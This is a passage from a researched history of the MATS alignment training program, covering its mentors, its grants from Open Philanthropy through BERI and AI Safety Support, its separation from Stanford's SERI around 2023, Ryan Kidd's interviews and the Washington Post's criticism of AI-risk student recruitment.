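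The third claim, about rejecting doubtful applicants, follows from the first. A weak scholar uses up a mentor's hours, and since SERI let mentors leave whenever they liked, the program might also have lost the mentor after a bad match. The organisers seem to have been strict. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* gives a total of 155 scholars from late 2021 to the autumn of 2023. Subtracting the five in the pilot and the 31 and 58 in the next two cohorts leaves 61 for summer 2023, about 13 per cent of that summer's 460 applicants.

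In practice, the organisers admitted people they had doubts about, but only to the online stage, which cost little. They then used the sprint and the training period to decide who would go to Berkeley, which shifted risk from the mentors to the applicants. One commenter on the 2023 call had heard that many people learned only near the end of training that they could not continue, when it was too late to find another summer job. Others replied that each mentor made the decision, and that Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, would probably take more people for training than he could keep.

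That conflicts with SERI's aim of reaching capable people who lacked money or contacts or were wary of risk, since they are the most likely to be put off by a hard essay and a provisional place. The organisers were partly aware of this, since they kept urging people who did not meet all the criteria to apply, and said that past scholars had got in without expecting to. They could see which of the scholars they admitted did badly, but they had no comparable way of knowing how many good researchers they had turned down, so they would have struggled to tell whether they were being too strict.

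In the same document SERI described the program as "mentor-centered", and the organisers took this far enough that entry tests differed widely between mentors. In 2023 Owain Evans set applicants no questions. Nanda now uses a work test that takes about ten hours, according to Kidd, who thinks it is extremely good at finding the right people.

### Mentors, employers and places

The table covers the four cohorts that began under the Stanford name. For summer 2022 and winter 2022–23, it gives the mentors' employers that MATS lists, though MATS does not say the list is complete. The call for summer 2023 named mentors without their employers. They included Ethan Perez of Anthropic, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI.

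| Cohort | Place | Scholars | Mentors | Mentors' employers included | Mentors known to work at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2021–22 | Online, then probably Berkeley | 5 after the trial | 1 | MIRI | 0 |
| Summer 2022 | Online, then Berkeley | 31 | 7 | OpenAI, ARC, MIRI, EleutherAI, Aligned AI | 0 |
| Winter 2022–23 | Online, then Berkeley | 58 | 17 | Anthropic, MIRI, ARC, Redwood Research | 0 |
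| Summer 2023 | Online, then Berkeley | About 61 | 15 | Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI | 0 |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Redwood Research are nonprofits in Berkeley. EleutherAI is a research collective that releases open models, and Aligned AI is a start-up. Most of these organisations already had people doing alignment research full-time, and in 2022 few such organisations were universities.

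The pilot's location is the least certain. SERI said in April 2022 that it had provided an office and housing for the first cohort, but did not say where. Berkeley is the best guess, because Kidd went there to meet the organisers and spent early 2022 at the Lightcone offices.

Many mentors returned, so the 40 mentor places in the table went to far fewer people. The three calls name 25 different mentors, while MATS gave the total up to the autumn of 2023 as 26. The extra person is probably the seventh mentor of summer 2022, whom the April call did not name. Hubinger mentored in all four cohorts, and Wentworth in every one after the pilot. Hebbar, who had probably been a scholar in the pilot, was a mentor by the following winter, alongside Nate Soares of MIRI. The organisers wanted scholars to become mentors, and Hebbar's case suggests that this could happen quickly.

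None of the 25 seems to have worked for Stanford at the time. One or two may have held part-time posts there that went unnoticed, but that would hardly change the result. A program at Stanford with Stanford professors as mentors would have looked very different. Its research would have differed too, because the people Kidd had read and met in Berkeley would not have chosen the topics.

### The London extension

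In 2022 the organisers raised the possibility of promising scholars continuing for two months after the Berkeley stage, in either Berkeley or London. By 2023 the extension had become four months, probably in London, and by that autumn London was the default. To extend, scholars needed their mentor's support and usually had to find outside funding.

Scholars who had started in Berkeley worked for a time at the London premises of Conjecture, an AI company. Open Philanthropy paid Conjecture to provide the office and operations support.

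Visas may have been part of the reason for the move to London, though the organisers did not say so. They told applicants that people from countries in the American visa-waiver scheme could stay for up to 90 days. The winter stage in Berkeley took 53 of those days, so another two months there would have exceeded the limit. Moving to London would have allowed scholars from many countries to continue. Kidd later helped to found the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for researchers, so London became a second base for the program's network as well as an overflow site.

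### What Stanford supplied

SERI gave the program its name and, at least at the start, its organisers. By October 2022 Kidd, Warlop and Smith were describing MATS as a joint initiative of SERI and BERI, with support from Conjecture and Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that ran the Berkeley offices where Kidd had worked. A 2023 list named AI Safety Support, another nonprofit, in place of Lightcone. Stanford appeared on both lists only through SERI.

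The organisers told applicants in October 2022 that "SERI itself cannot provide any funding" and that an outside fund would pay the stipends.

In 2023 a consulate told an applicant to submit J-1 documents. The applicant asked the organisers for them and learned that MATS could not offer J-1 visas because it was "an educational seminar and independent research program". Scholars had to enter the country as business visitors or under the visa waiver. American universities routinely sponsor J-1 visas for visiting students and researchers, and Stanford could have sponsored the scholars if it had treated them as its own visitors, so the lack of J-1 visas is good evidence that it did not. MATS now provides J-1 visas as an independent organisation.

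In their calls for applicants, the organisers also did not offer academic credit, a Stanford affiliation, library access or a meeting with a Stanford professor. In 2023, they listed groups at Berkeley, Cambridge, MIT and New York University where scholars might continue alignment research, but none at Stanford. People recruiting under Stanford's name would normally mention any benefits the university was providing, so it probably provided none of this kind.

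The calls for applications don't cover who employed Kidd and his colleagues, who signed the leases in Berkeley, or whether anyone at Stanford had approved the program or could have stopped it. These omissions are weak evidence about how MATS was governed, because applicants rarely care who can close a program down. Luby and Edwards may have advised the organisers privately, and the university may have had rules for student initiatives that covered MATS. MATS now gives participants a form for contacting its board of directors, but in 2022 the organisers gave only their own contact details and named nobody above them.

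## The grant records: who was paid to run the program

Open Philanthropy's grant pages show who received the money for MATS, information that the calls for applicants mostly left out. Most of the pages are a single paragraph with the sum, the recipient and the purpose.

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and other organizations pay them. Good Ventures pays some directly, and others go through charities that manage money for donors. MATS's *Financial Transparency*, a list of the donations it has received, records much of Open Philanthropy's money as coming "via" the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A tax filing may therefore name a different payer from the one on the grant page.

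### Grants under the Stanford name

The table covers Open Philanthropy's published grants to SERI and to programs that carried SERI's name. Each amount comes from Open Philanthropy's page for that grant.

| Date | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Stanford University | $250,000 | Student research and speakers, under Luby and Edwards |
| January 2021 | SERI | $1,500,000 | Two years of student fellowships, research, career development, speakers and faculty support |
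| After January 2021 | SERI | $630,000 | General support |
| March or May 2021 | BERI | $210,000 | Stipends for SERI's summer fellowship |
| June 2022 | BERI | $400,000 | SERI's summer fellowship |
| November 2021 | BERI | $195,000 | MATS pilot |
| April 2022 | BERI | $1,008,127 | MATS, second cohort |
| Probably 2022 | Conjecture | $457,380 | MATS, London extension |
| November 2022 | BERI | $2,047,268 | MATS, third cohort |
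| November 2022 | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | MATS, third cohort |
| June 2023 | BERI | $428,942 | MATS, fourth cohort |
| June 2023 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | MATS, fourth cohort |

Many of the pages are undated, but Open Philanthropy usually noted which earlier grant a new one followed. For example, when it funded the fourth cohort, it referred to its "November 2022 support" for the third. Two dates remain uncertain. Open Philanthropy linked the Conjecture grant to its April 2022 support, so it probably made that grant before the larger ones in November. *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative General Support* lists the $630,000 gift under a funding category with the same long name as the one used for the fourth MATS cohort, which suggests a date of 2022 or 2023.

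Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* dates the first grant for summer stipends to May 2021, but Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* dates it to March. Open Philanthropy may have approved the grant in March and paid it in May. At the 2020 rate of $7,500 per student, the grant would pay for exactly 28 students, about three times the nine projects SERI featured from that summer.

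The seven MATS grants total $6,915,557. BERI received $3,679,337 (53 per cent), AI Safety Support $2,778,840 (40 per cent) and Conjecture $457,380 (7 per cent). Stanford received none of the money, although Open Philanthropy named SERI as a partner in all seven grants.

BERI could have passed some of its share to Stanford, but Cause IQ's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which summarises the nonprofit's tax filing for 2023, lists only two grants for that year, neither of them to Stanford. It is unclear whether BERI passed any money to Stanford in 2021 or 2022, or whether the other two recipients did.

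Stanford may also have supported MATS with money meant for SERI. The $1.5 million grant ran for two years from January 2021, a period that included the pilot and the summer 2022 cohort. Open Philanthropy listed "career development opportunities" among the grant's purposes, which is broad enough to cover some of the organisers' time. The organisers said SERI had no funding to offer, but a Stanford employee could still have helped for a few hours.

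Open Philanthropy's grants to SERI itself came to $2,380,000. It named Stanford University as the recipient of the first grant and only SERI for the others, but the university was probably the legal recipient of those too, since SERI is part of Stanford. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* supports this, listing Stanford University as the receiving charity for a $56,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2020. If Stanford did receive all of Open Philanthropy's grants to SERI, its share was about 24 per cent of the $9.9 million in the table. All of that share was for education and research on catastrophic risks in general.

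Open Philanthropy's wording suggests a closer connection between MATS and Stanford than the payments do. It described the third and fourth cohorts as part of "SERI's" program, and seems to have thought of MATS as SERI's project and of BERI as SERI's partner. But it classed the first MATS grants under risks from advanced AI and the grants to Luby and Edwards under global catastrophic risks, so it did not treat MATS as just an extension of their teaching.

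The published grants also aren't a reliable measure of what each cohort cost. They come to about $33,000 per scholar for the second cohort, $62,000 for the third and $27,000 for the fourth. The fourth cohort had more full-time training than the third, so it is unlikely to have cost less than half as much per person. The organisers may have carried money over from the winter, or other donors may have filled the gap. The published sums can also change. Open Philanthropy updated the figure for the second cohort in January 2023, four months after the scholars' stay in Berkeley had ended.

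### What BERI did for university groups

MATS says BERI was its fiscal sponsor until 2024. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives donations for a project without charitable status. It usually signs the contracts and employs the staff, and it is legally responsible for how the project spends the money.

The Long-Term Future Fund, a small fund in the effective altruism movement, gave BERI $14,838 in 2017, just after Andrew Critch created it. The fund's *March 2017* explains that BERI was independent of any university so that it could help several organisations and act more quickly than a university could. By the start of 2024, BERI was working with 37 university groups (BERI, 2024).

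The best-documented reasons for using BERI are speed and hiring. In *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (2022), BERI's director, posting as sawyer, wrote that BERI could, for example, hire a research assistant for a month on two days' notice, pay a contractor in another country, or buy from a supplier the university did not support. He thought this also improved morale, because researchers could finish things they cared about.

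In January 2022 BERI surveyed 58 people it worked with across 14 university collaborations, and 28 replied. On average, respondents said 35 per cent of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and another 54 per cent would have been slower or taken more of their effort. These figures are probably too favourable, since BERI ran the survey itself, mostly contacted people it had helped recently and heard from fewer than half of them. Even so, respondents described real trouble with university administration, and one praised BERI's help with processes that were "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible".

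Overheads are a less certain reason. Universities usually keep part of a research grant to pay for buildings and administration. A hypothetical 10 per cent charge on the seven MATS grants would have given Stanford about $690,000. That would give organisers and donors a motive to go elsewhere, but nobody involved seems to have mentioned it publicly. Visas were, if anything, a reason to stay, because Stanford could have sponsored J-1 visas.

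The program's design probably mattered more, because the organisers needed to pay people who were neither students nor employees of Stanford and to house them in another city at short notice. BERI already handled stipends for SERI's summer fellowship when the pilot began, so SERI could extend that arrangement.

The summer fellowship stayed at Stanford under that earlier arrangement, so the payments to BERI are weaker evidence against Stanford's control than they first appear. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* also lists SERI among the purposes of the Founders Pledge money that BERI received in 2021. Money for a Stanford program could therefore go through BERI without the program leaving Stanford. However, the summer fellowship also had a share in SERI's own grants, and there is no published grant to Stanford for MATS.

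BERI's tax filing for 2023 lists Ryan Kidd as co-director of MATS, working 40 hours a week for $149,845 a year, according to Grantable. Cause IQ lists Christian Smith as director of the program, with a salary of $137,700. BERI therefore employed both leaders in the last year that MATS used Stanford's name, and Kidd's full-time job would have left little room for another at the university. It is less clear who employed the organisers in 2021 and 2022, and some may have been volunteers, students or SERI staff.

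BERI had 30 employees in 2023 but only two full-time core staff, so most of the others presumably worked on projects such as MATS. Two people could run payroll and sign contracts for dozens of groups but could hardly supervise their research. BERI's directors probably had the legal power to dismiss Kidd or close the program, but in practice they probably left decisions about it to him and Smith. This is an inference from how fiscal sponsorship normally works, since BERI and SERI have not published an agreement about MATS.

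### Dating the separation

In June 2023 Open Philanthropy still described MATS as SERI's program, but by November it had changed the description. It gave BERI $2,641,368 for "its collaboration with AI Safety Support" on MATS, and gave AI Safety Support $732,631 for its collaboration with BERI. It did not mention SERI in either grant. It also used the program's new name, "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", instead of "ML Alignment Theory Scholars". Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* confirms the date of the larger grant. In a December report, MATS described itself as "formerly SERI MATS".

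The organisers therefore probably ended the connection with SERI between June and November 2023. They may have ended it slightly earlier, because funders often reuse the wording of previous grants. Neither Stanford nor MATS seems to have announced the decision, so it is unclear who made it and whether anyone at the university objected.

MATS may have had few legal ties to SERI to end. BERI and AI Safety Support already received the grants, and BERI employed the directors, so the organisers could leave SERI by no longer calling MATS a SERI program. Moving a program out of the university would normally involve transferring staff contracts, money or property, and the published records show no such transfers.

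MATS became its own legal entity, MATS Research Inc., at about the same time. MATS lists its articles of incorporation and a 990-N for 2023, a short notice that American charities can file instead of a full tax return if they normally take in no more than $50,000 a year. So the company must have existed by the end of 2023, but with little or no money. Its first listed donation is $1,000 from BERI on 29 January 2024. Another $499,000 followed four days later, so the $1,000 was probably a test of the bank details. BERI had paid it $1.5 million by early June.

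MATS may have grown too large for its sponsor, BERI. Open Philanthropy's two 2023 grants to BERI for MATS totalled $3,070,310. If BERI received all of that money within the year, it was equal to 42 per cent of BERI's 2023 revenue. BERI had two core staff, so it would have had good reason to want a project of that size to hire its own administrators.

MATS dropped SERI as a partner in the second half of 2023 and left BERI's sponsorship around the turn of the year. As far as the records show, only leaving BERI changed who was legally responsible for the program.

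MATS has since set up a British company, MATS Research UK Ltd. It is limited by guarantee, which means it has members instead of shareholders. Its only member is the American charity, MATS Research, which therefore controls both offices.

### Who has paid since

Open Philanthropy continued to support MATS after it stopped naming SERI.

| Date | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | BERI | $2,641,368 | The MATS program |
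| November 2023 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Winter 2023–24 cohort |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Programs 6.0 and 7.0 |
| June 2024 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | Programs 6.0 and 7.0 |
| October 2024 | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | Extension for up to 10 mentors and scholars |
| December 2024 | MATS Research | $660,000 | Research expenses, winter 2024–25 cohort |
| March 2025 | MATS Research | $2,321,550 | Research projects and extensions, winter 2024–25 cohort |

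Open Philanthropy made two separate grants, worth $5,763,638 together, for Programs 6.0 and 7.0, the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 cohorts, counting from the pilot. They are easy to mistake for one grant published twice, because *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* and *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* describe the purpose in the same words, a month apart, and list similar sums. But MATS recorded receiving $3,000,000 in June 2024 and $382,029 that November, which together exactly match the grant to MATS Research. The sum for AI Safety Support does not appear among its receipts. AI Safety Support probably spent its grant on the program directly, since MATS lists no donations from it.

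The same is probably true of the extension money listed for October 2024 in Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension*. MATS's own receipts therefore leave out about $3.1 million that Open Philanthropy awarded for the program in 2024, so an estimate of that year's cost based on them would be too low.

The payment MATS received on 30 December 2024 equals the $660,000 in Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses*. But Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* lists $2,321,550 for March 2025, which matches no single receipt or pair of receipts from the funder that year. The funder may have combined it with other money in a later payment, so for 2025 it is safer to use the receipts alone than to add the published grant to them.

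MATS lists about $6.2 million in cash donations for 2024 and $20.9 million for 2025. Open Philanthropy gave $4,042,029 of the 2024 total, or 65 per cent. If BERI's donation came from Open Philanthropy's earlier grants, as seems likely, the share was 89 per cent. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, and Good Ventures together gave just over $20 million, or 96 per cent. This was nearly three times the total of all seven grants under the Stanford name.

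Impala's *MATS RESEARCH INC*, a profile based on the charity's 2024 tax filing, lists revenue of $6.3 million and a largest grant of more than $4 million. The profile's AI-written summary is therefore wrong that no funder provided half of the revenue. The filing shows expenses of $2.9 million, which left MATS with net assets of $3.4 million at the end of the year. If MATS had suddenly lost its funding, that would have covered only about a year of spending at the same rate.

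MATS depended on a single donor, Open Philanthropy, long before it became independent of Stanford. Open Philanthropy funded SERI before the MATS pilot existed and paid for every cohort that used Stanford's name. MATS then changed its name, partner and legal home without needing a new main funder, which must have made leaving Stanford much easier. If the money had come from a Stanford fund, the organisers would have needed the university's consent or a new donor.

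Smaller donors have contributed throughout. By June 2022 SERI had received $125,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's wiki. In 2023 Founders Pledge gave BERI $881,000 for two other collaborations and "MATS London", but Cause IQ does not list the amount for each. Founders Pledge gave MATS Research $584,000 in 2024, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $289,000 in 2025. Two donations came through Vanguard Charitable and Schwab Charitable, which pass on money for clients who can remain anonymous.

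AI companies have given MATS services instead of cash. Anthropic provided model credits worth an estimated $35,000 in 2024, and Google gave an award worth about $100,000 in 2025. The only donation that MATS lists for 2026 is access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro and Codex, worth about $120,000. MATS probably had cash from other sources that year, since it was moving to three cohorts. It may have been slow to update the list, or still spending the $11.8 million that Coefficient Giving sent in July 2025.

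## What the founders, the professors and the critics have said

The grant pages and tax filings don't explain why MATS left SERI. Most of the public testimony from the people involved comes from Ryan Kidd, whose *Talks & Presentations* lists three podcast interviews, on 4 January, 30 January and 1 February 2026.

All three hosts had ties to his field. Nathan Labenz disclosed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that he had donated to MATS and supported it as an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and that MATS sponsored his show. The episode came out two weeks before a MATS application deadline, and Labenz urged listeners to apply. BlueDot Impact, which released *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, grew out of the Cambridge reading course that supplied the pilot's participants. Jacob Haimes, the host of Into AI Safety, works with Apart Research,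 which runs its own fellowship.

Kidd has a larger stake than any of them. He leads MATS, recruits for a living, and has to keep the program's donors convinced of its value. He also writes on his website that humanity has "a narrow window to get the foundations right" on AI. His job and that belief both give him reasons to make the program sound necessary. He has less reason to misreport who left and when, though he was recalling events from four years earlier.

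### The change of leadership

Kidd writes on the Effective Altruism Forum that he organised a group at the University of Queensland from 2017 to 2021, and that in 2022 he finished his physics doctorate there and became co-director of MATS. In between, the pilot took place and the organisers invited him to help run the next cohort.

He told Into AI Safety that the organisers then "ended up leaving". Oliver Zhang went to help found the Center for AI Safety, and Victor Warlop stayed to help with one more program. Zhang signed the call for applications in April 2022 but not the one in October, so he probably left between the two. Warlop signed both, so he must have stayed until at least the autumn. Christian Smith, who signed in October, had studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford.

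Kidd seems to regard Zhang and Warlop as the founders, since he called Zhang "the other co-founder" just after mentioning Warlop. MATS's staff page, however, lists Kidd and Smith as co-founders. The title may refer to the charity set up in 2023, which Kidd and Smith led from the beginning. In any case, when MATS dropped the Stanford name, the people running it were not those who had started it.

The turnover must have weakened the personal tie to Stanford. Zhang and Warlop had built the program inside SERI and would have known its professors and student organisers. Kidd knew SERI as a participant and as a researcher it had supported. Smith was a former Stanford student, but that gave him no obligation to the university. Once Kidd and Smith took over, nobody in charge had an obvious reason to keep the program at Stanford.

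Kidd said the organisers liked the advice he gave as a participant and asked him to join them. He did not mention a professor, a hiring committee or anyone else at Stanford, although a university that governs a program usually has some part in choosing its next director, if only by approving the appointment. Luby or Edwards could have approved the choice without his knowing.

Still, the new leaders probably did not cause the move to Berkeley. Kidd met the organisers there during the pilot, so the program's centre was already shifting when he was only a participant. When Open Philanthropy funded the summer 2022 cohort, one stated aim was to connect scholars with "the Berkeley alignment research community". Zhang's next organisation was also outside Stanford, so he might well have taken MATS out of the university himself if he had stayed. The Stanford name lasted for months after he left, and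 Open Philanthropy was still describing MATS as SERI's program in June 2023.

Kidd told Haimes that from the start he had tried to work out how Open Philanthropy made its decisions and to copy the method, which he said was one reason MATS survived when many projects launched in 2022 did not. Haimes called this a red flag, or at least an orange one, because it sounded as if MATS chose its mentors to attract money. Kidd denied this. He said that early on the grant managers had discussed with MATS what kinds of research they wanted to support, but that for at least two and a half years MATS had chosen mentors without consulting them.

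Two and a half years before the interview was the summer of 2023, about when the Stanford name disappeared. So by Kidd's own account, an outside body, the funder, did have some influence over the research during most of the Stanford period. That fits the grant records, which show Open Philanthropy paying for every cohort. Kidd also said it was hard to find anything worth funding that Coefficient Giving had not already funded. He may be right, but his organisation gets nearly all its money from Coefficient Giving, so he is not the best judge.

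### Kidd's case for working in one place

Kidd advises anyone who wants a technical safety job in the United States to move to the Bay Area, and calls the move "a no-brainer". He compares it to actors moving to Los Angeles and people in finance moving to New York. He considers London the other main centre for AI safety, with Washington some way behind.

Kidd's argument has three parts, one of which is the unpublished knowledge that passes between people who share an office. He thinks researchers don't publish it partly because some of their honest opinions would look bad in public. He named Constellation and FAR Labs, both in Berkeley, and the London Initiative for Safe AI as offices where people could pick it up.

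Kidd thinks references are an important reason why former MATS scholars have done well. An academic can win support with a well-cited paper and a supervisor's recommendation, but he thinks people who want to start an organisation have no such standard route. Funders therefore rely on the opinions of respected researchers, and newcomers can most easily impress those researchers in person. Employers also ask MATS directly whom they should hire.

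Kidd also said that at a remote program's career fair he could meet at most its 300 participants, and admitted that he could not manage even that. If the same 300 people came to the Bay Area, each might meet a thousand others, making 300,000 connections instead of 300. The comparison shows why one well-connected visitor can't replace an office full of people, but 300,000 is an upper limit that nobody would reach. A scholar in a twelve-week program would have to meet about twelve new people every day, including weekends.

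Kidd's own career fits his argument, since a visit to Berkeley led to his job. But two other things he said weaken it. He recalled that "everyone" moved to the Bay Area in the summer of 2022 and that very few of them got jobs, because they had come about two years too early. Living near employers evidently did little good until the employers were hiring. He also said that choosing the right people matters more to MATS's results than training them. If so, many of its successful scholars might have done well elsewhere, and their careers are weaker evidence for the value of Berkeley than they seem.

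Haimes lives in Colorado and works for entirely remote organisations. He accepted that being there had value, but asked whether people who could not or did not want to move were out of luck. Kidd replied that they could spend about three months on a program such as MATS, get much of the benefit and then start a group at home. He also recommended remote courses and SPAR, the remote research program. He conceded that these could not offer the same contacts, because experienced researchers would also have to give up their time to take part.

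Later in the interview Haimes made the objection more sharply, saying that people who run outreach for AI safety try to reach as many newcomers as possible and convince them that the problem is urgent. Those who can't move to one of the hubs, he said, are then left with a sense of duty and little support. He counted himself among them.

Kidd said that MATS had always accepted some remote participants and would pay for flights if they could come for even a week. It would not pay for offices elsewhere, because of the cost and because it wanted to encourage people to come. He added that MATS selects the people it can turn into research leaders fastest, rather than those who would gain the most from the program, and that many of its scholars go on to supervise beginners in other schemes. This is a reasonable defence of MATS as a way to build up the field, but a weaker answer to Haimes, who complained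 about what the field owes to people it has recruited and can't use.

The argument also doesn't explain why MATS had to leave Stanford, which is in the Bay Area, about 40 miles by road from Berkeley. A scholar at Stanford could have gone to Berkeley for a meeting or a party. Kidd's case depends on daily contact in particular offices, and all the Bay Area offices he named were in Berkeley or San Francisco. It better explains why scholars wanted to work in Berkeley than why the program stopped being Stanford's, since a university can rent an office in another city.

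### The Washington Post's criticism

In July 2023 The Washington Post published a critical article by Nitasha Tiku about students and AI risk, with Stanford as its main example. Tiku reported that wealthy technology donors were recruiting students at elite universities to prioritize fighting rogue AI over other threats. Open Philanthropy alone had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a "pipeline of talent" that included think tanks, prizes, research grants and scholarships. It would also pay student leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their groups' expenses.

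The Post reported that Open Philanthropy had given Luby and Edwards more than $1.5 million to launch SERI, and described the initiative as supporting student research in AI safety. The amount was roughly right, though the larger grant came after the launch. The description of the work was misleading, because most of the student projects that SERI featured in 2021 were not about AI.

Tiku did not mention MATS, which would have fit the claim better because it dealt only with AI and had received nearly $7 million under Stanford's name. But MATS required applicants to show that they already wanted a career in alignment, so its grants helped people act on an existing interest. If donors changed anyone's mind, they probably did so earlier, through student clubs and reading groups.

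Gabriel Mukobi, who had just graduated from Stanford, shows how hard it is to tell persuasion from a person's own judgement. During a gap year, when his main concern was animal welfare, he first heard the idea that AI could wipe out humanity and found it hard to believe. He then joined the university's effective altruism club, and by 2022 rapid progress in AI had made the warnings seem more convincing to him. The club may also have influenced him.

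That summer Mukobi announced a new group, Stanford AI Alignment, which planned to recruit widely and "funnel" the most promising students towards careers in the field. He wrote that the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", because some people regarded the field as disreputable. About 100 students had completed its discussion courses by the time of the article, and its first seminar counted for credit. He hoped to make Stanford a centre for AI safety, but thought it lagged behind Berkeley, where younger professors worked on alignment. His plan would have done little to close that gap, at least at first, because it kept the group away from professors who might have become interested.

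Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's work on ethical AI, told the Post that the conversation had been "hijacked". She and other critics argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage, or models trained on artists' work without payment. Other critics, including Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with money in technology companies, think that such fears will slow progress.

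Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, agreed that racist algorithms deserved a strong response. He argued that both they and the larger dangers arise because AI systems don't behave as their programmers intended. Open Philanthropy had concentrated on the larger dangers partly because other people considered them too speculative, which was also how people had seen pandemics before Covid-19.

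Levine's argument applies to only some of the critics' examples. A lender may not intend its software to discriminate, and better methods for making software follow its designers' aims could help. But a company that trains a model on artists' work without paying them has usually done so on purpose, and the system may be working as intended. Alignment research can do little for the artists, who need a law or a contract. Gebru's complaint about attention is harder to settle, because it depends on public concern about AI being fixed, and worry about one kind of harm might instead make people take others more seriously.

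### The funder's reply

On the Effective Altruism Forum, an Open Philanthropy employee replied to the article and thanked Tiku for letting the funder respond to several points before publication. The employee accepted that "nearly half a billion dollars" was a fair figure for the funder's spending on AI over eight years, if its grants for effective altruism and existential risk were counted as partly about AI. But the employee said that less than 5 per cent of this (under $25 million) had gone to student groups, courses and similar activities.

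The employee also explained that the $80,000 was the rate for someone taking a year off to organise full-time in an expensive city, and that most grants were much smaller. Most grants for expenses were also much smaller than $100,000. One American organiser's typical budget was about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for online services and $3,000 for a retreat, or $7,500 in all.

These figures show that most of the half billion did not go to undergraduates. They don't refute the broader claim, because Tiku also counted think tanks and research grants as part of the pipeline. It is unclear whether the 5 per cent includes programs like MATS, which trained many recent students but was neither a student group nor a course in the usual sense. If it doesn't, the share spent on bringing young people into the field would be higher.

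The reply also addressed Gebru's point. People don't usually see concern about a large future rise in sea level as a distraction from today's storms and droughts, and the employee thought the same should hold for AI. The comparison is partly fair, but climate scientists broadly agree that both harms have the same physical cause, while AI researchers in 2023 had no comparable agreement about whether biased software and human extinction belong to one problem.

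### Luby and Edwards on AI and other risks

Edwards and Luby, the two professors who launched SERI, disagreed about AI. Edwards told the Post that he had expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, which he called "ultraserious". Some cared more that AI could become as clever as people and destroy humanity. If he noticed this when he first taught the course, in spring 2019, the students' interest came before Open Philanthropy began to fund his and Luby's work, though the movement may already have influenced them.

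Edwards did not share their fear. Asked whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, he answered "Not happening", because too many people were involved in running them and would be for another 20 or 30 years. He thought a bigger threat was climate change, which he had worked on for decades, recently as a member of the United Nations' climate panel. But ChatGPT and the rapid release of new models had convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety. Luby was more easily persuaded. He had rearranged his AI lectures so that students would see the imminent risks, and said that nobody needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be worried. Both men were speaking in July 2023 and may have changed their minds since.

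Edwards's remarks on online forums bear most directly on MATS. He liked how readable the posts were and noticed that authors revised them after comments, much as academics revise papers. But he objected that experts did not check the ideas as precisely as in peer review, and he described "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out." The MATS pilot had worked in much this way, using forum posts as its test and one researcher to judge them. Edwards, a director of SERI, did not name MATS and may not have had it in mind, but his criticism applied to a program that had started under SERI's name.

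Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at Princeton, similarly told the Post that the movement had gained influence through social structures for exchanging ideas. Kidd would probably agree, since he recommends offices and personal contacts for that purpose. He sees this as a strength because he believes the people who matter most in a young field talk to each other before they publish, but Edwards worries that nobody outside the circle is in a position to tell them they are wrong.

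Edwards has some credibility on this subject because he had little to gain by criticising a movement supported by Open Philanthropy, which had funded SERI. But like most professors, he had a professional interest in defending academic review.

He told the Post that interest in AI safety was growing among Stanford's faculty, and that a new postdoctoral fellow would soon teach a class on alignment in the computer science department. It would be "a regular Stanford class", not one run by students and outside experts. Stanford was therefore taking control of how alignment was taught there in the same months that MATS stopped using Stanford's name.

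### The missing explanation

In December 2021, in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, the organisers of the pilot offered to publish an account of how they created MATS if readers were interested. At least one reader was, but the account does not seem to have appeared. Neither Zhang nor Warlop seems to have explained in public why the program later left SERI, and Haimes did not ask Kidd about it. Jeyapragasan, CISAC and the university also seem to have been silent, but this is less certain because any of them could have mentioned it somewhere obscure.

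Without an explanation from someone involved, no one can say who made the decision. Kidd and Smith may have wanted their own name for a program that no longer had much to do with Stanford. The university may have asked them to stop using its name, which would mean Stanford controlled the name even if it controlled little else. Or Luby and Edwards may have been glad to see the program go, given Edwards's doubts about how the field does its research. The grant records would look much the same in each case.

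Bad publicity seems a weak explanation for the name change. The Post's article came out during the months when MATS probably dropped SERI's name, but Tiku did not mention MATS, and the organisers may have decided on the change before she published. The scandal over FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, is not a strong explanation either. Kidd told Into AI Safety that MATS had never taken FTX money, so Stanford had no FTX grant to the program to worry about, although it might still have disliked the association with the movement. Luby and Edwards could probably settle the matter, because as SERI's directors they would have known whether anyone at Stanford had objected.

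## Surveys and career counts: what became of the fellows and scholars

In the summer of 2022, SERI and two other existential risk initiatives ran paid research fellowships, and their organisers wrote a joint survey for the fellows. SERI had 33 fellows, the Swiss initiative (CHERI) had 21 and the Cambridge one (CERI) had 24. The survey had three questionnaires, given at the start, middle and end of the fellowships. Of the 78 fellows, 68 completed at least one questionnaire, 50 completed the last and only 20 completed all three.

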